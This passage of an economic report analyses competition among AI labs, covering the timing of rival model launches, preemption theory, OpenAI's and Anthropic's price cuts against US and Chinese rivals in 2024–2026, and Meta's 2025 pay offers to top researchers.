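### What one rival launch costs

These results show how much a lab loses when it releases nothing new, but not how much of that loss any single rival launch causes. In the four weeks after a comparable rival release, a version's revenue share typically fell by about 23 percent, compared with about 21 percent in four-week periods without such a release. Zhang and colleagues found only 310 periods without one, mostly for models far from the frontier, because comparable rivals came out more than once every two weeks. Each version was already losing share to earlier releases when the next rival release came out.

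If the market does not grow, the median frontier version earns about as much over its lifetime as it would in 21 weeks of sales at its four-week rate. By this rough calculation, launching a week later would cost a lab about 5 percent of the model's lifetime revenue, and launching a day later would cost less than 1 percent. The true loss should be smaller, because the lab's previous model keeps selling in the meantime. Losses of this size could justify bringing a launch forward by several weeks, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5.2, but they don't explain well why two labs would launch on the same morning.

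*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that some releases mainly attracted new users, while others took demand from competing models. Economists call the second effect business stealing, because the firm gains at a rival's expense rather than by creating new value. The study also found that many applications use several models at once, so a customer can try a new model without dropping the old one.

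Customers try new models quickly but take longer to move most of their work to them. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, or within the same week for programming applications. Zhang and colleagues estimated that customers complete half of their eventual shift in about five and a half weeks. A lab that responds within a month can therefore still reach many customers before they have finished moving.

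### The one-week gap

Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026. Zhang and colleagues counted 30 frontier releases in that period, including 8 from Anthropic. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's.

Anthropic may have kept finished models ready and released them when a rival launched one. It may also have followed its own schedule, as labs release models so often that almost any date falls soon after another lab's launch.

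The short gap between rivals' releases and Anthropic's could be due to chance. If the 22 rival releases had fallen at random over 116 weeks, the median time from the latest rival release to an Anthropic release would have been about three and a half weeks, which is longer than the actual gap. But with only eight Anthropic releases, random timing would still give about a 22 percent chance that at least half came in the same week as a rival's release or the week after.

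The median wait expected by chance also depends on how many rival releases are counted. The paper's analysis of falling sales uses a larger set of 62 frontier versions from roughly the same period. If 50 of those came from Anthropic's rivals, that wait would be only about a week and a half. The paper does not report how long rivals took to release after Anthropic did. If that gap was also about a week, the case for a deliberate reply would be weaker.

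### Why firms move early

Economists call a contest a preemption game when each firm moves earlier for fear of being second. Suppose two labs are working on similar models. If the first launch comes in month 12, the lab that launches first earns 100 and the other earns 60. For each month earlier that the first lab launches, it earns 5 less because its product is less finished, while the second lab still earns 60.

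1. Lab A plans to launch in month 12 and earn 100.
2. Lab B would then earn 60, but it can earn 95 by launching in month 11.
3. Lab A foresees this and considers month 10, which would earn it 90 instead of 60.
4. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month until month 4, when the first lab would also earn only 60. Neither lab gains by going sooner than that.

The labs compete to be first until the first launch comes eight months early and being first no longer has any benefit. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) proved the general result that, with two firms, the threat of preemption leaves both with the same profit. This result does not always hold with more firms. They also showed that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt the technology late.

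How much labs hurry should therefore depend on how much they gain by being ahead. In the OpenRouter model, three equally capable developers would each hold 27 percent of the market. A developer that moved 0.3 units ahead, about three and a half months of progress, would rise to 46 percent, while one that fell 0.3 units behind would drop to 14 percent. The incentive to lead is strong, but the reward comes from having a better model and lasts only until rivals catch up, so launching an equally good model a few hours earlier brings almost none of it.

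To compare competing firms with a cartel, Zhang and colleagues also simulated two developers that each decided every month whether to release. When a release cost 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer released four to six times a year, usually a month or two after its rival and never in the same month. At some higher costs, the simulation did not settle into a stable pattern. The alternating releases look something like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but nothing in the simulation would lead two labs to launch together.

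Launching first may matter more for publicity than for sales. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) studied 66,935 models on Hugging Face, each adapted from someone else's published model. Among models with similar download counts, those released a month later received about 3 percent fewer "likes", and those released in a week with twice as many competing models received about 5 percent fewer. These effects are small, and likes do not measure quality. The drop in crowded weeks is also a reason to avoid a rival's launch day.

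### Reasons to wait

A later product can earn more if the extra time makes it better. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can keep improving a technology before selling it. Under some conditions, each rushes to launch before the other. Under others, one firm launches a weaker product early, and its competitor makes more money by launching a better one later. In the paper's worked example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they value quality. But each firm can launch only once. An AI lab can release a model now and an improved one a few months later, so it has less reason to wait.

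Firms also wait so they can keep profiting from the product a new one would replace, an example given in *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026). A lab with a dominant model has more of this profit to lose than a challenger. Anthropic, for instance, took this risk when it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best seller. Each release also has fixed costs for evaluation, safety work and server setup, which discourage labs from launching every small improvement.

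If a model could help attackers break into computer systems, a lab may delay the general launch and give defenders access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) found that early access for defenders was the lab's best option in 80 to 95 percent of simulated cases. Defenders need the head start because they have to build and test a repair, while an attacker only needs a working exploit. The result is tentative because some of its inputs were estimates from language models.

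Economists disagree about whether the danger of a shared disaster would slow a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, pause or restart while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the best model gets too far ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, each firm does best by racing. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

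Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, the winner takes almost everything, and a disaster would hurt both players equally, whichever of them caused it. The harm from a disaster therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, so a larger possible disaster does not make either player wait.

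The two economic models differ mainly in what a firm gains by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the risk and keeps earning from its existing technology. In Tan's model, a firm that waits gives up the prize and still suffers the disaster if its rival causes one. Today's AI releases are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, because labs release repeatedly and the ones that come second stay in business. A lab that believed the next release would decide the whole contest would be closer to Tan's case.

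### Which customers and which rivals?

OpenRouter's customers are mostly application developers who chose the marketplace because it lets them switch. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to switch more slowly because they have to test a new model in their own systems first. OpenRouter's traffic also leaves out the labs' own chat applications, where the lab usually replaces the old model for everyone at launch. The old version then loses its traffic quickly, but the lab keeps the customer.

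The 96 percent loss in a year applies to single versions, not to the whole business of a lab that keeps releasing new ones. The paper estimates that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, 39 to 50 percent of its lead in capability disappears within a year. It found no measurable decline in the extra revenue over that time, though the estimate was imprecise. A lab with loyal customers may therefore have less need to respond immediately to a rival's release than the figures for single versions suggest.

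The study groups Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba with US labs as "rivals", so the 84 percent does not measure competition among US firms alone. It is also a share of tokens, not dollars, which gives more weight to cheap models that handle a lot of text. When the authors re-estimated customer choice without DeepSeek's models, the effect of capability fell only from 2.74 to 2.46. That suggests customers' interest in better models did not depend on DeepSeek, but it does not show which rivals took the lost sales. Because the data identify each developer, a researcher could repeat the accounting with US and Chinese rivals counted separately.

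The study comes closer to separating open-weight competition from the rest. In its model, a developer that stopped releasing while everyone else continued would lose about 87 percent of its share in a year. If every developer of proprietary models stopped, each would still lose about 41 percent to open-weight alternatives that kept improving. US companies also release open-weight models, so this comparison doesn't separate US from foreign competition. The 41 percent figure probably understates the pressure from open models, because the calculation uses the leftover group to represent them, and that group excludes DeepSeek's paid models, which are counted among the rivals.

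## Are the price cuts aimed at US rivals or Chinese ones?

US labs have aimed price cuts at both US and Chinese rivals. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheapest models to about those of Chinese open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic priced their most expensive models to compete with each other. The labs say they are passing on savings from lower running costs, which explains some of the cuts well but the largest one poorly.

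### What counts as a price cut

The press uses "price cut" for three things. A lab can lower the list price of a model already on sale, release a new model that does similar work for less, or charge less for a monthly subscription. A lab can change a list price overnight, so a cut can be a quick response to a rival. A cheaper new model takes months to build, and its running cost is largely settled before the lab knows what rivals will charge. Subscription prices matter mostly to individuals and offices, who don't pay by the token.

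Suppose a job reads 10 million tokens and writes 2 million. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the job would have cost 10 × $10 + 2 × $50 = $200. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 and $20, it would have cost $80. GPT-6 Sol's prices were $2 and $10, according to OpenAI's price page, so the same job would have cost $40.

The flagships have since become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the job would cost $160 with either. The table lists the main prices in order. Many of the 2026 prices come from a timeline in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

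| Price date | Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Sample bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 / $30 | $160 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 / $15 | $80 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $45 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 / $75 | $300 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | $100 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $55 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $110 |
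| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | $1.96 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot | $3 / $15 | $60 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $100 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | $1 / $6 | $22 |
| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 / $1.20 | $4.40 |
| 21 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, down from $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $80 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $200 |
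| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $80 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $40 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $160 |

Besides these two prices, labs charge a lower one for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. AI agents use a lot of cached input because they re-read the whole conversation at every step of a long task. Anthropic kept the other two prices for Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 but cut the cached-input price by 75 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

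Woolf estimated that the change made coding agents 70 to 75 percent cheaper to run, but that would require re-reading to make up nearly the whole bill. If an agent re-reads 100 million tokens, takes in 2 million new ones and writes 1 million, its bill falls from $170 to $95, or 44 percent, excluding the charge for storing text. The model's headline price did not change.

A model can also cost more per task at the same price per token if it uses more tokens. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6, although both had the same token rates.

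### Falling prices in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI cut its per-token prices by nearly 90 percent between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, a year-end review by the education company DeepLearning.AI. GPT-4o launched in May 2024 at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo and was cheaper still by August. OpenAI also offered a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, for $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

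Google eventually went lower, cutting Gemini 1.5 Pro to $1.25 for input and $5 for output, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to $0.075 and $0.30. All four prices were exactly half of OpenAI's for the corresponding models. The two companies had different chips and models, so their costs are unlikely to have differed by such a neat ratio, and Google probably based its prices on OpenAI's.

Chinese companies were fighting a price war of their own that year, with DeepSeek charging $0.14 and $0.28 for one model. *Prices Tumble* placed them at the low end of the market and the contest between Google and OpenAI at the high end. It also attributed lower prices partly to open-weight models, but its main examples were American ones, Meta's Llama models, which cloud companies could offer without paying to develop them.

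In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80 percent, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. It said the model was unchanged and that it had found a cheaper way to run it.

Anthropic took longer to lower its prices. Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, cost a third as much as Opus 4 had in May. The Decoder called this a response to growing price pressure, and VentureBeat saw it as a move against OpenAI and Google. Google had released Gemini 3 six days earlier, which gave Anthropic enough time to change a price but not to design a cheaper model. Anthropic also had a reason from its customers, one of whom said in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that earlier Opus models had been "cost prohibitive".

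### Price rises

Prices have also gone up. In September 2024, during the price war with Google, OpenAI introduced o1-preview at $15 and $60, more than GPT-4 Turbo had cost. In April 2026, despite Chinese competition, it charged $5 and $30 for its best model, GPT-5.5, double the price of GPT-5.4 according to the news site gentic.news. DeepSeek released V4 Flash the same month at about a fiftieth of GPT-5.5's price on the sample bill.

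The investor Tunguz found that Google was raising prices too, though its Gemini 3.1 Pro still cost less than half as much as its rivals' flagships. He proposed that labs cut prices when cash is plentiful and market share matters, and raise them when cash is tight. On his account, all three companies had reached the stage of raising prices by spring 2026 because they were spending so much on data centres. Contrary to his theory, prices fell that summer even though spending stayed high.

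### How often do labs change a price?

Labs rarely change the price of a model after releasing it. Zhang and colleagues studied the OpenRouter marketplace and found that the list prices of proprietary models changed in only 4.8 percent of months. At that rate, a model would go almost 21 months between price changes, but developers typically withdraw a model after 16. When the price of a widely used model did change, it went up as often as down.

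Customers still get much more for their money each year, because new models are better value than old ones. The paper related each model's price to its capability, its speed, the amount of text it can handle at once and two other features, then tracked the price of a model with fixed features from week to week. That price fell by 71 percent a year, so a job that cost $100 one January would cost about $29 the next, at the same quality.

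Following the same models over time gives a very different result. Their prices fell by 14 percent a year on a simple average but rose by about 11 percent when heavily used models were given more weight. Two popular models caused the rise. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026, both after low introductory prices had won them customers.

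The average price that customers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year. They could have bought last year's quality for 71 percent less, but many bought better models instead.

The study also tested whether US labs responded to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which cost about a tenth as much as established ones when they drew attention in January 2025. If labs had cut prices in response, prices should have fallen most for the most expensive models over the following eight weeks. Prices barely moved, and models priced 2.7 times further above DeepSeek's changed by about 3 percent relative to others. DeepSeek did not set off a round of price cuts, though it may have led labs to charge less for models they released later, which this test would not detect.

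The summer of 2026 was unusual because OpenAI cut the list price of all three versions of GPT-5.6 within six weeks of putting them on sale.

### Which rival prompted each cut?

The table puts each cut to the same three tests as the launches.

| Cut | A rival's earlier act | Cost or changed plan | Do falling costs explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, 2024 | Each other's prices | Lower prices on existing models | Partly, but not the exact halving |
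| o3, June 2025 | None named | Lower price on an existing model | Yes, on OpenAI's account |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gemini 3, six days before | None known | Possibly |
| Google AI Plus, June 2026 | None named | Less income per subscriber | Unknown |
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Cuts it expected from Anthropic | None, as it had decided nothing | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 models, since April | 80% off within three weeks of launch | Only in part |
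| GPT-5.6 Terra, July 2026 | Several, in the same month | 20% off within three weeks of launch | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, four weeks before | A three-month discount | Poorly |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | Earlier cuts by both labs | None known | Largely |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Fable 5.2, days before | None known | Partly, but not the identical price |

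In June, Google cut the price of its entry-level AI Plus subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month. Sherwood News' *Welcome to the OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google price wars* pointed out that Google can sell AI at a loss for longer than its rivals because it has advertising revenue to support it. That gives Google a reason to undercut other US labs, but it is not evidence that one of them prompted this cut.

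That week Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to do the same. Its anonymous sources said the talks were at an early stage. OpenAI had good reason to expect cheaper models from Anthropic, which had said in its Claude Opus 4.8 announcement that it was working on models with many of the same capabilities at a lower cost. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of its earlier Mythos Preview.

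No other report describes a US lab planning its prices around another US lab so directly. But OODA Loop's *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* described businesses already adopting tools that switch between models, including some Chinese ones, to save money.

OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol (the most capable), Terra (the middle) and Luna (the cheapest). On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, and left Sol's unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) remarked that such cuts often come months after a launch, while these came after three weeks.

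Most coverage linked the cuts to competition from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* named Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash as the competition. Two weeks later Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described US labs as fighting to keep customers who were switching to Chinese models. Stenlund (2026), in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, gave a similar account in Swedish and cited the Financial Times for the Luna cut.

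Customers were looking for cheaper models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive".

The prices are better evidence. The cut took Luna from $22 to $4.40 on the sample bill, below the $6.09 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Woolf reproduced a chart from OpenAI's announcement that plots quality against cost per task, and observed that Luna would have lost to V4 Pro on it without the cut. OpenAI evidently had DeepSeek in mind. The text of OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead compares Luna with Anthropic's Fable 5, and reports that Luna beat it on a test of professional work at almost 99 percent lower cost per task.

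Kimi K3 is a less convincing cause of the cuts, although it was in the news. It cost $60 on the sample bill, far more than Luna even before the cut. Terra's input price of $2.50 was already lower than K3's, and its output price of $15 was the same. Google had also released two cheaper Gemini models just over a week before the cuts, so Luna had a new American competitor as well as a Chinese one.

The August cut to GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like a reply to Anthropic. In mid-July, Altman wrote publicly that Sol was "half the price" of Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be happy to offer a quarter (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). Sol's input price was half of Fable's, but its output price was 60 percent of Fable's. Then, on 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at $5 for input and $25 for output, which made Sol the more expensive of the two.

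On 21 August OpenAI cut Sol's price to $4 for input and $20 for output. Outlook Business noted that both prices were lower than those of Opus 5 and Fable 5. Sol was still more expensive than Kimi K3. Earlier that month B360 (2026), a Nepalese business magazine, reported that some of China's best-known AI companies were raising their prices.

The discount was temporary. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gave 21 November as the earliest end date. A lasting fall in running costs would not explain a temporary discount very well.

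**The September and November models.** OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models on the same day in September, so neither could have set its price after seeing the other's announcement. But GPT-6 Sol cost a fifth as much as Fable 5.1 on the sample bill, which more than met Altman's July offer, and it also undercut Kimi K3. The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn cited figures from Vercel, a cloud company, showing open-weight models taking market share from US labs, so OpenAI had reason to care about both US and Chinese rivals.

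OpenAI made a smaller cut a week later, on 29 September, when it replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. It kept the main prices the same but charged 5 percent of the input price for re-reading text, as its October price page confirms. The rate for GPT-6 Sol had been 10 percent, and Anthropic already charged 5 percent for Opus 5.5. OpenAI can't have built a model in a week, but it could easily have changed this rate after seeing Anthropic's. In October Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic in the price war.

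OpenAI and Anthropic matched prices on their top models instead of undercutting each other. GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September at $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5.1. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, the programmer Willison (2026) called the model "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". Fable 5.2 was on sale at $8 and $40 by 9 November, according to the Claude guide claudefa.st, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November at the same price. Two different models are unlikely to have identical running costs twice in a row, and Chinese prices were nowhere near this level, so OpenAI was almost certainly following Anthropic's prices.

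In the one-nation case, without Chinese models, flagship prices would have had the same reference points, but OpenAI would have had much less reason to cut Luna's price so deeply.

### Lower costs and share sales

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are passing on savings. Anthropic said in its announcement of Opus 5.5, quoted by Woolf, that the model "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5, and its pricing reflects that". According to Nolan, OpenAI attributed its September prices to better caching and to running its models more efficiently.

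In July, OpenAI said it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level code that runs its models, which helped reduce the cost of serving "the model" by 20 percent. It also said that experiments Sol designed made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's engineers on how Sol found calculations that the system could do in advance or skip.

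A firm that keeps the same percentage margin would turn a 20 percent fall in cost into a 20 percent fall in price, as happened with Terra. Savings of that size don't explain Luna's price cut from $1 to $0.20. Even if the two savings were separate and applied fully to Luna, they would lower its cost by about 30 percent, which would bring the price down only to $0.70. OpenAI published no separate cost figure for Luna, which may have had larger savings or started with a very high margin. Otherwise, the company accepted a much smaller profit on each token.

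The cut probably reduced Luna's revenue too, at least at first. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how customers respond to price implies that an 80 percent cut roughly triples a model's share relative to the group of free, small and untested models. Tripling sales at a fifth of the price would reduce revenue by about 40 percent. With the higher price sensitivity in the study's nested model, the loss would be about 9 percent. These estimates may overstate OpenAI's loss, because expensive models often have advantages missing from the data, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The estimates also leave out the extra tokens that existing customers use when the price falls.

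Lower costs and competition partly overlap as explanations for the price cuts. Efficiency determines how far a lab can cut prices without losing money, and rivals affect how much of the savings it keeps. The cost explanation is therefore strongest for the September models, which the labs designed to be cheap to run, and weakest for a large or temporary discount on an existing model.

Planned share sales are harder to test as an explanation for the price cuts, because a lab preparing to list could lower prices to attract customers and make growth look better, or raise them to bring profits closer. Stenlund reported that investors were asking for proof that the labs' spending could pay off, which would be a reason to raise prices. Anthropic was preparing its offering when it released Opus 5.5, so it may have set that price partly to attract customers. The explanation is weaker for OpenAI, which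 had said it was unlikely to list before 2027, according to Wallstreetcn. A share sale also cannot explain why, on the same day, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent but left Sol's unchanged.

### Does a price war speed up the frontier?

A price cut could change the pace of development by affecting how much money labs earn and what kind of model they need. It is not racing in itself, because it doesn't make any model arrive sooner.

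Woolf cites data from Vercel's gateway, which routes requests to many developers' models, showing that total spending rose between April and October 2026 even though the cost per token fell by 57 percent. Customers must therefore have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Tom's Hardware compares the hope that lower prices will increase spending to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. However, higher spending does not guarantee higher profits, and some of the money spent through Vercel's gateway goes to open-weight models.

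Price competition also gives labs a strong reason to build better models, because customers on OpenRouter care so much more about capability than price. The best model there improved by about one unit a year on the study's scale. A lab three months behind is therefore about 0.25 units short, and the demand formula gives the discount it would need to keep the same share:

1 − e^(−2.74 × 0.25 / 0.69) = 63 percent.

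A lab that wants to avoid discounts of that size has to stay close to the frontier.

This incentive may be weakening. The effect of capability in the demand formula fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, while the effect of price stayed the same. Traffic had become concentrated on a few leading models of similar quality, according to the paper. Many customers may already have all the capability they need for everyday work. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that using frontier AI for such work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Even with the lower figure, offsetting a three-month lag takes a discount of about 60 percent, so the incentive remains strong among OpenRouter's customers.

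Efforts to cut costs can speed up research more directly. In the work that made GPT-5.6 cheaper to run, an AI model designed hundreds of experiments, monitored training and intervened when problems arose. OpenAI described this as a feedback loop in which better models find further savings. A lab that learns to automate such work can use the same methods to develop its next model, and it can use chips it no longer needs for customers for research. But labs short of chips would want these savings even without a price war, so competition explains only part of the effect.

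Price wars could slow development by leaving labs with less money for training. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were reducing their own ability to profit from AI. Tom's Hardware put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $600 billion by 2030 and reported that the company had missed important revenue targets earlier in 2026. A lab in that position could eventually have to train smaller models or train them less often. Competition for cost-conscious businesses can also draw engineers towards cheaper models. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, were not a major step up in capability.

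There is little sign yet that a lack of money is slowing the labs down. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, each better than the last on most of its published tests, while cutting prices. Investors have been paying for much of the labs' research, and as long as they continue, a lab can sell models at a loss and still train expensive new ones. If they stop, the price war will matter much more, and Google, with its advertising income, will be better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to keep going.

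## What did labs offer for top researchers, and what did the bidding achieve?

In 2025, Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in shares that would vest over several years. It built a new team this way, and OpenAI raised pay in response. But several recruits soon left, and the bidding probably helped Meta catch up more than it advanced the best models.

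### Meta's 2025 campaign

Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was personally emailing Google DeepMind researchers in early 2024 to recruit them. Meta's spending rose sharply in June 2025, when it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new "superintelligence" group. Meta also approached researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, counted 16 hires, 10 of them from OpenAI.

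The best-known figure came from Altman, the head of a competing lab. He said on his brother's podcast on 17 June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses as high as $100 million and even larger annual pay, but that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). Altman had probably heard about the offers from the people who received them, but he also had an interest in making Meta look desperate. He said in the same interview that he had heard Meta regarded OpenAI as its biggest competitor, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman says Meta offered OpenAI staff $100 million bonuses* (2025).

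Ten days later, according to unnamed sources cited by Gurman and Wagner (2025), Meta signed four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Sternlicht (2025) wrote in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* that Altman now appeared to be at least partly wrong.

Meta rejected the $100 million figure. Spokesperson Andy Stone called such statements false and said people had misrepresented the company's pay packages. Chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth told employees that Meta was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles. Neither man denied that the sums were very large. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese business essay, reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers were real.

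WIRED published a fuller account at the start of July, describing packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. According to a summary in The Decoder (2025), WIRED's sources were several people with direct knowledge of the deals, and at least ten of the offers had gone to OpenAI employees. The packages included shares that vested immediately, meaning the employee owned them outright from the start. Employees usually lose any shares that haven't vested when they leave.

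Meta's package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, was worth more than $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg's sources (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*). Meta confirmed only that it had hired him. TipRanks, an investment site relaying Bloomberg, reported that packages like his combined a salary, a signing bonus and a larger amount in shares. Much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service. Apple did not try to match the offer.

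The largest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta offered him a package worth as much as $1.5 billion. That total assumed the highest possible bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price. Tulloch declined, but joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms.

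| Figure | What it measures | Origin | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Signing bonus | Altman | Weak: he was a rival, and Meta denied it |
| Over $100 million | First-year pay, shares included | WIRED's sources | Good, as an offer |
| Up to $300 million | Pay over four years | WIRED's sources | Good, as an upper limit on offers |
| Over $200 million | Pang's pay over several years | Bloomberg's sources | Good, but he may receive less |
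| Up to $1.5 billion | Best case in an offer Tulloch declined | Wall Street Journal's sources | Poor guide to anyone's actual pay |
| $14.3 billion | Investment in Scale AI | Reported deal value | Strong, but it is not a salary |

### How one contract produces several headlines

A hypothetical contract shows how Altman, Stone and WIRED could each have described the same offer. It includes a salary of $1 million a year for four years, a cash signing bonus of $16 million and shares worth $280 million on the day of the offer. Of those shares, $90 million worth vest in the first year and the rest over the next three.

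- The signing bonus is $16 million.
- First-year pay is 1 + 16 + 90 = $107 million.
- The whole package is 4 + 16 + 280 = $300 million, or an average of $75 million a year.
- If the share price rises by half before any of the shares vest, the package is worth 4 + 16 + 420 = $440 million.

A researcher who resigns after a year keeps at most $107 million, and some contracts also require early leavers to repay part of the bonus. If the first $90 million in shares vests on the first day, it works much like a signing bonus, although Meta could truthfully say the bonus was only $16 million. Siegler similarly argues in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer* that the signing bonuses in the real offers were probably exaggerated, but the total packages were not.

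The headline amount also overstates what a recruit gains by moving. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a DeepLearning.AI review of 2025, Meta's offers included compensation for shares that recruits gave up by leaving their old employer. If the researcher in the example gives up $40 million in unvested shares, the first year's gain is $67 million minus the old salary.

These offers went to very few people. Fortune (2025) reported that base salaries for research engineers at Meta reached $440,000 and that shares and bonuses could double or triple a package. Tripling the top salary gives about $1.3 million a year, while WIRED's upper figure averages $75 million, almost 60 times as much.

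### How the other labs replied

In a memo to staff, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared Meta's recruiting to a home robbery (钟, 2026, *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*). OpenAI also began improving its pay after losing staff to Meta, which is better evidence of pressure than the memo.

In October 2025 OpenAI let employees sell some of their shares to investors. More than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion worth, an average of about $11 million each, and 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to 宁. Employees of a private company can't normally sell shares whenever they like, so a sale like this removes one reason to join a listed company such as Meta. It isn't clear that OpenAI held the sale for that purpose. The sale could also have made staff more likely to leave, because people who have already sold their shares lose less by leaving.

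OODA Loop reported that Anthropic's Amodei said he would not match Meta's offers because it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Cost is another reason not to match. If a lab raises one researcher's pay by $50 million and gives 40 equally good colleagues the same raise, the total cost is more than $2 billion.

Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind used noncompete clauses to keep some departing staff from working for rivals for six to 12 months. DeepMind is based in London, whereas most of the US labs are based in California, which generally does not enforce such clauses. New models overtake old ones so quickly that after a year's wait, a researcher's knowledge is much less current when they join a rival.

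### What does a bid reveal?

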